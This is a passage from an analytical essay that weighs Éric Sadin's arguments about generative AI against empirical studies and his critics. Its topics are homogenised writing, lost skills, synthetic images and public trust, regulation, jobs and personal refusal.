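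Both studies measure what machines write, but Sadin's prediction is about people. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha came closer to testing it in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They had 118 people in India and the United States write short pieces on subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions as they typed. With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards American styles, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. This is good evidence for Sadin's claim about uniformity. It also shows that some people have to change their writing much more than others to reach the common style, which Sadin's general talk of homogeneous language leaves out. It doesn't show that the change in the Indian participants' writing lasted after the suggestions were gone.

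How much uniformity matters also depends on what people ask chatbots to write. Creative content made up 58% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues classified, but one of their examples is a product description for a slim iPhone case, and few copywriters wrote such descriptions in their own voice even before chatbots. Uniformity matters more in personal writing, such as a love letter or a school essay about one's grandmother.

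### Promptism and the loss of ability

In *La Vie spectrale*, Sadin expects the habit of typing prompts to spread until people treat any human difficulty as a set of instructions to issue. Ramos Castro reports that Sadin calls this "generalised promptism" and links it to neoliberalism, which he thinks cuts life into ever smaller pieces for practical ends. Sadin had tried out the idea in Buenos Aires in May 2023, when Página/12 reported him as saying that ChatGPT requires instructions and makes us capricious, and that this leads people away from making things and from politics.

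Promptism helps explain how the subject of *La Vie spectrale* can feel all-powerful while doing less and less. He gives orders all day and is always obeyed. Sadin calls the result a "devitalised subjectivity" (p. 186) and warns of humanity's "vegetative becoming" (p. 187), the most extreme form of desubjectivation. The French *végétal* suggests a plant, which stays where it is and takes in what reaches it.

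Long before ChatGPT, people gave orders to secretaries and waiters, and secretaries wrote their employers' letters. Unlike them, a chatbot doesn't tire or expect any consideration in return. Someone who spends the day with it might become curt with colleagues, but she might also save her patience for them. We can't settle this with the concept of promptism, but we could by observing the same people over several months.

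A fable in Sadin's 2025 book puts his worry about ability more clearly. Young nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders, then compete to outdo one another. One morning some of them announce that they have invented automata that will produce any song on request. Nearly all the birds accept with delight, stop practising, and settle into a corner of the nest. The automata sing in the style of the old songs, but the birds would have lost just as much if the machines had been brilliant composers, because they lose their voices by not using them. Sadin's fear for the first person therefore doesn't depend on his doubtful claim that machines only repeat. If anything, his fear becomes more justified as machines improve, since people have less reason to struggle with a paragraph when a better one is available at once.

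Testing this requires taking the machine away again, as Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the hint-giving version by 127%. Everyone then sat an exam without help. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot, while those who had used the hint-giving version largely avoided this harm.

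The experiment supports Sadin's claim that people can fail to develop an ability because a machine exercises it for them, and that they may not notice while their marks are good. But it tested mathematics over a few lessons, so it provides little evidence about whether adults who already write well will forget how. It also counts against the 2025 book's most sweeping claim, that once people start to give up an ability, the process is irreversible except for a few determined individuals or groups. The students who received hints used a machine throughout but lost little or nothing, because they still had to do the work.

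Sadin's last step, which links speaking in one's own name to freedom and plurality, is harder to test. It is plausible enough in a classroom, where a pupil who has never had to put an objection into words will find it hard to make one. It is less plausible for an immigrant who uses a chatbot to write to her landlord in French. She uses the letter to make the complaint she intended, about the heating, even if the chatbot picks the most probable words. Without it, she might have stayed silent or signed something she couldn't read.

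## Synthetic images, distrust and Sadin's call for refusal

Sadin objects to people using AI to produce pictures on request, as he does to their using it to write letters. He developed his argument about images mainly after *La Vie spectrale*, in the 2024 interview with Sarchman and in *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*. Anyone can now get a picture by describing it. As these pictures come to look like photographs, he argues, people can no longer tell the two apart, and they begin to doubt their own eyes and then one another. Sadin told Libération in October 2025 that a society needs common references as well as common principles. Without them, he said, people don't understand one another, and this adds another cause of violence.

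### The Pope, the neighbour and the princess

Sadin's best-known example is the picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer jacket, which a man from the Chicago area made with the image generator Midjourney in March 2023. He also imagined someone who has a problem with a neighbour and posts a generated picture online of the neighbour hitting a person. Sarchman then brought up the family photograph of Kate Middleton, the Princess of Wales, that Kensington Palace released in March 2024 amid rumours about her absence from public life. News agencies noticed the same day that the photograph had been altered and told their clients to stop using it.

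Only one of these pictures, the Pope in his jacket, is known to come from an AI system. The one of the neighbour is hypothetical. The princess apologised for editing the family photograph, and its faults, such as a missing piece of her daughter's sleeve, look like the result of ordinary retouching.

Sadin cared more about the conversation it started than about the method. He predicted that in two years you would show someone a photograph and they would ask whether you believed it. Something similar had already happened the month before the interview appeared, when the princess announced in a video that she had cancer, twelve days after the photograph came out. Some people online insisted that AI had produced the video, but it was real. The agencies had also shown, however, that professionals can still catch an altered picture and say so publicly, which is one way for a society to keep its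 common references.

### Pictures that fool nobody

Two of Sadin's terms date from 2025. "Generalised indistinction" is a state in which nobody knows where an image came from or what kind of image it is. A "fantasmatic image" (from the French *fantasme*, "fantasy") is a picture that comes from one person's wishes or delusions and imposes that person's view on everyone else. His example is the AI video that Donald Trump shared in February 2025, which shows Gaza as a beach resort where Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu lie by a pool. Sadin says such pictures make any whim seem conceivable and calls them "simulacra", although two years earlier he had considered Baudrillard's concept obsolete.

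The terms describe different problems. Indistinction requires viewers to be unsure what they are looking at, but hardly anyone could have mistaken the Gaza video for news footage, and its maker said he meant it as satire. Trump had proposed a "Riviera of the Middle East" at a press conference three weeks before he posted the video. The idea became conceivable because a president announced it, and the video mostly gave people something to share.

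Sadin goes further in the 2025 book, predicting that the categories of true and false will become obsolete and give way to a "fantasmatic atmosphere" in which artificial scenes become part of how people picture the world. Sébastien Navarro quotes the passage in À contretemps' *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*. The prediction is hard to reconcile with Sadin's own neighbour example, because a fake picture of a man hitting someone does harm only if the people who see it still care whether he did it.

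### How often people are fooled

Researchers can at least measure indistinction. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's online game Real or Not, in which players judge 15 pictures one at a time. About 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgements in one week of August 2024, and 62% were correct. Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. Roca and colleagues think people would probably do worse with newer generators.

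More recent videos gave a similar figure. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025, using clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each person watched nine AI videos and nine real ones of everyday scenes, all without sound, and the average score was 62.5%. Someone who recognised a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would average the same score.

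Recognition rates vary widely around this average, depending on the kind of video. In a smaller test with 87 people and 36 clips, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found that viewers recognised 79% of the AI clips that animated a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. For clips made from a description, Sadin's indistinction has more or less arrived, provided that people have only the picture to go by. Outside a laboratory they can often see who posted a clip, but they are also scrolling, and nobody is asking them whether it is real.

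### Doubting what is real

Sadin's more original prediction is that people will stop believing genuine pictures. Roca and colleagues found cases of this in their game, where only three of the thousand or so images had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the United States national archives. The hardest, which players judged correctly 12.6% of the time, shows American troops in Afghanistan under odd light, with a helicopter's rotor blades apparently frozen.

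These are exceptions, though. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers answered "real" slightly more often than "AI" overall, since they averaged 64% correct on real clips and about 57% on AI ones. The study nevertheless describes a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, and viewers did take real nature footage for AI about half the time. In the larger American experiment, "real" and "AI" answers were almost evenly balanced.

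Before they started, the participants that Xue and colleagues tested expected to get 62% right, which is almost exactly what they got. But they overestimated how they compared with others, and the average participant ranked themselves well above the middle of the American population. Overconfident participants were more likely to call a video human-made and more willing to share it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a little of the doubt Sadin fears might slow the spread of fakes.

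In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested whether seeing fakes lowers trust by showing 2,005 people in Britain versions of a synthetic video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Viewers were more likely to be uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. This is close to the mechanism Sadin describes. Lower trust isn't necessarily a loss, however, if the news didn't deserve to be trusted.

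Teaching people to look for fakes could make them suspicious of everything, and some earlier experiments found this effect. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), however, reports that short tips about specific visual faults helped people detect AI images without making them more sceptical of authentic ones. The effects of a brief lesson don't show what several years of synthetic pictures will do, but they are evidence that people can become alert to fakes without losing faith in photographs.

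In the reverse of the neighbour example, a man who really was filmed hitting a passer-by can now say that the video is AI. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". It is probably the best version of Sadin's worry, because a liar can create enough doubt to escape the consequences even if most people still judge most pictures correctly.

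Still, people have always been able to fabricate anything in writing. A typed sentence contains no evidence that it is true, so readers consider who wrote it and whether someone else confirms it. They may learn to treat pictures the same way. Sadin could reply that this makes everyone depend more on newspapers, courts and agencies just as trust in them is weakening. He would have a point, but then the remedy would be to strengthen those institutions, whereas his politics favours refusal.

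### The pause letter and the ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. Sadin ridiculed them both in Buenos Aires that May. According to Página/12, he called Harari a "prehistoric" historian and said it was incoherent of Musk to promote AI while warning of catastrophe. He said one could ban the technology and send the tycoons off to practise permaculture, but he doubted this would have much success.

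A year later he told Sarchman that he had taken a firmer line in December 2022, when people were asking for a moratorium, and had said that AI development should be banned rather than paused. If he meant the famous moratorium letter, the date must be wrong, because the letter came out more than three months later. The two positions are compatible, since he could want a ban and still expect not to get one.

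He is equally scornful of regulation. In the same interview he described officials with their folders, lobbies and bills as out of touch with reality, and a chapter of the 2025 book is called "The great illusion of regulation". He told Libération that "technofascism" is a simplistic label for a coalition of interests. Technology companies want profits, politicians see digital innovation as capitalism's bright future, firms and public bodies want to cut costs, and billions of users enjoy the convenience. This account helps to explain his scorn for regulation, since a government that belongs to the coalition is unlikely to restrain it.

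Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It addresses a case much like Sadin's faked neighbour, and shows that legislators can prohibit a harmful use of AI without pausing or banning everything else. The ban has been in force for only a few days, so it is too early to tell whether the apps will disappear.

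Sadin could reply that the amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Hardly any politician wants to defend nudification apps, but many want companies to adopt AI quickly. Regulation is therefore not an illusion, but it may well be weakest where Sadin's coalition has the most influence.

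### Jobs without successors

Sadin expects resistance to come from people whose work is at stake. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new technologies destroy some occupations and create others. Sadin accepts that this often happened, for example when robots entered car factories in the 1980s, but he thinks the pattern has ended. He says AI is taking over the intellectual and creative tasks that service jobs depend on, and that no "quaternary" sector exists to employ the people who lose those jobs. He lists journalists, translators, lawyers and teachers among those in danger.

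In 2024 Sadin said, correctly, that services provide more than two thirds of jobs in industrialised countries. By 2025 he was saying that they provide over 70% of jobs worldwide, but the true share is about half. Services also include cleaning, nursing and driving, where much of the work is physical. Sadin answers that humanoid robots will soon do many everyday tasks, which makes his claim depend on a second technology.

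The fact that nobody can name the next sector also proves little, because a weaver in 1820 couldn't have named her great-grandchildren's jobs either. A better argument for Sadin's conclusion is that earlier machines did particular kinds of work, so displaced workers could move to work that machines couldn't do. A system that learns new intellectual tasks might take the new jobs as well. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make this more plausible than it was when *La Vie spectrale* appeared. But the number of jobs lost will also depend on what AI costs, who is liable for its mistakes and what customers will accept. In both interviews, Sadin gives figures for the size of the service sector but none for jobs that AI has eliminated.

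Sadin is concerned about more than wages. Some of these occupations take years to learn and give people pleasure and recognition that no unemployment benefit can replace. He also fears for audiences, and told Libération that if everyone generates a private novel, film or song to suit their own tastes, they lose the interest in another person's singularity that he considers the meaning of art.

### From Hollywood to Guadalajara

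Sadin's model for resistance is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, because the writers acted before legislators did. They stopped work for 148 days, over streaming pay as well as AI. Under the resulting contract, studios cannot treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it, and must tell writers when material they are given is AI-generated. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The writers thus regulated AI by contract rather than refusing it. This worked because their union represents nearly everyone who writes for the big studios, whereas a freelance translator who turns down a job usually loses it to someone else.

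In February 2025, while France was hosting a world summit on AI, Sadin organised a "counter-summit" in Paris. Employees of private firms and public services, journalists and people from the arts described how AI was affecting their work. By his account the day was intense and well attended, but the momentum then faded. He therefore ended *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* with a practical guide containing seven non-negotiable demands and seven types of action. Its last chapter calls for "a Luddism of our time", a reference to the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

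Sadin told Libération in October 2025 that people had "two or three years" left to make themselves heard before automation became permanent. Navarro, who admires the book, senses in his À contretemps review that Sadin no longer quite believes in his own demands. The book gives him grounds for this. Its introduction says that giving up human abilities is irreversible for nearly everyone, so readers may wonder what the demands at the end can achieve.

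Sadin hasn't stopped trying, however. At the Guadalajara book fair in Mexico, which ended in early December 2026, he proposed an agreement for his own trade. Diario Jornada's *Éric Sadin advierte que la IA amenaza a los escritores* (2026) lists four measures:

- Publishers would invest jointly in systems that detect AI text.
- Contracts would forbid authors to use AI for writing.
- Publishers would certify that books are of human origin.
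- The same guarantees would cover translations of literature and the humanities.

Sadin would allow AI for research, as long as it does none of the writing. He also wants an international organisation of writers who reject automation. Qué!'s *Éric Sadin sentencia en la FIL de Guadalajara* (2026) describes it as a guild of "free and living" authors. He thinks the figure of the author could disappear in the early 2030s without such measures.

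This is his most practical proposal, but the detectors are a problem. If a detector wrongly flags one honest manuscript in a hundred, a publisher that receives 2,000 of them will have twenty innocent writers to investigate. The editor would also be relying on a machine to determine what is true, which is the power Sadin attacked in 2018. Drafts, notes and conversations with an editor would be better evidence, though checking them takes much more time.

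### Refusal and its critics

His message to individuals is stricter. On his November 2026 visit to Buenos Aires, he said that one can't be anticapitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude (Perfil, 2026, *Éric Sadin*). He told a theatre audience that generative AI should have been banned in schools because children are growing up unable to write or speak in their own name (Friera, 2026, *Éric Sadin*). In an interview with Fernández Irusta (2026, *Éric Sadin*), he suggested that God, if he exists, should punish us by making smartphones disappear for 24 hours.

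Personal refusal protects against some of the harms Sadin describes better than others. A woman who writes her own letters keeps her ability to write, whatever her colleagues do. But refusing to make synthetic pictures doesn't protect her from them, because she will still see other people's and her neighbour can fake one of her.

Besonías (2026), in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, objects to Sadin's whole attitude and finds his picture of AI paralysing. He accuses Sadin of determinism, because the 2025 book casts people as passive victims, and of forgetting how technology has improved medicine, food and working conditions. Without that progress, he suggests, a Sadin born to a working-class family might be working twelve hours a day in a mine instead of writing philosophy. He argues that every technology brings both gains and losses, as when a driver arrives sooner by car but loses the slow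 view of the landscape. As a teacher, he also sees teenagers who were hypnotised by their phones become alert when a lesson gives them a reason to.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Sadin's claim about irreversibility invites it, but he told Sarchman that the most important thing is to oppose the idea that these developments are inevitable, and his demands assume that people can act. In the Perfil interview, he conceded the benefits of earlier technology. Until the 1950s, he said, most tools let people move faster or lift heavier loads, and many industrial machines extended what people could do, even as they reduced factory workers to something like robots. He thinks generative AI differs because it replaces the faculties that make us who we are, which would make the examples of the car and the mine irrelevant.

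The line between helping the body and replacing the mind is less clear than this reply requires. In *Pharmacologie de l’« intelligence artificielle »*, the philosopher Alombert (2025) returns to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where writing is a *pharmakon*, a drug that can be both remedy and poison. It preserves knowledge, but people who rely on it stop exercising their memories. Alombert follows Bernard Stiegler in holding that neither individual minds nor collective life is possible without such external supports. If she is right, the first-person voice Sadin defends already owes a great deal to writing, a technology that took over part of the work of memory.

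Alombert thinks chatbots deprive people of knowledge of how to write and speak, much as industrial machines absorbed the skills of craftsmen. She also rejects the idea that chatbots are neutral tools that people use well or badly. But she concludes that we should transform AI so that it supports independent thought and relations with others. The chatbot that gave Turkish students hints instead of answers is a modest example.

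Sadin could reply that companies have little reason to sell the more demanding version to customers who are paying to avoid the effort. Alombert herself says the danger is greatest when a few private firms put their financial interests first. Her redesign therefore needs a school, a public body or a law to require it, and Sadin could support that only if he gave up some of his contempt for regulation.
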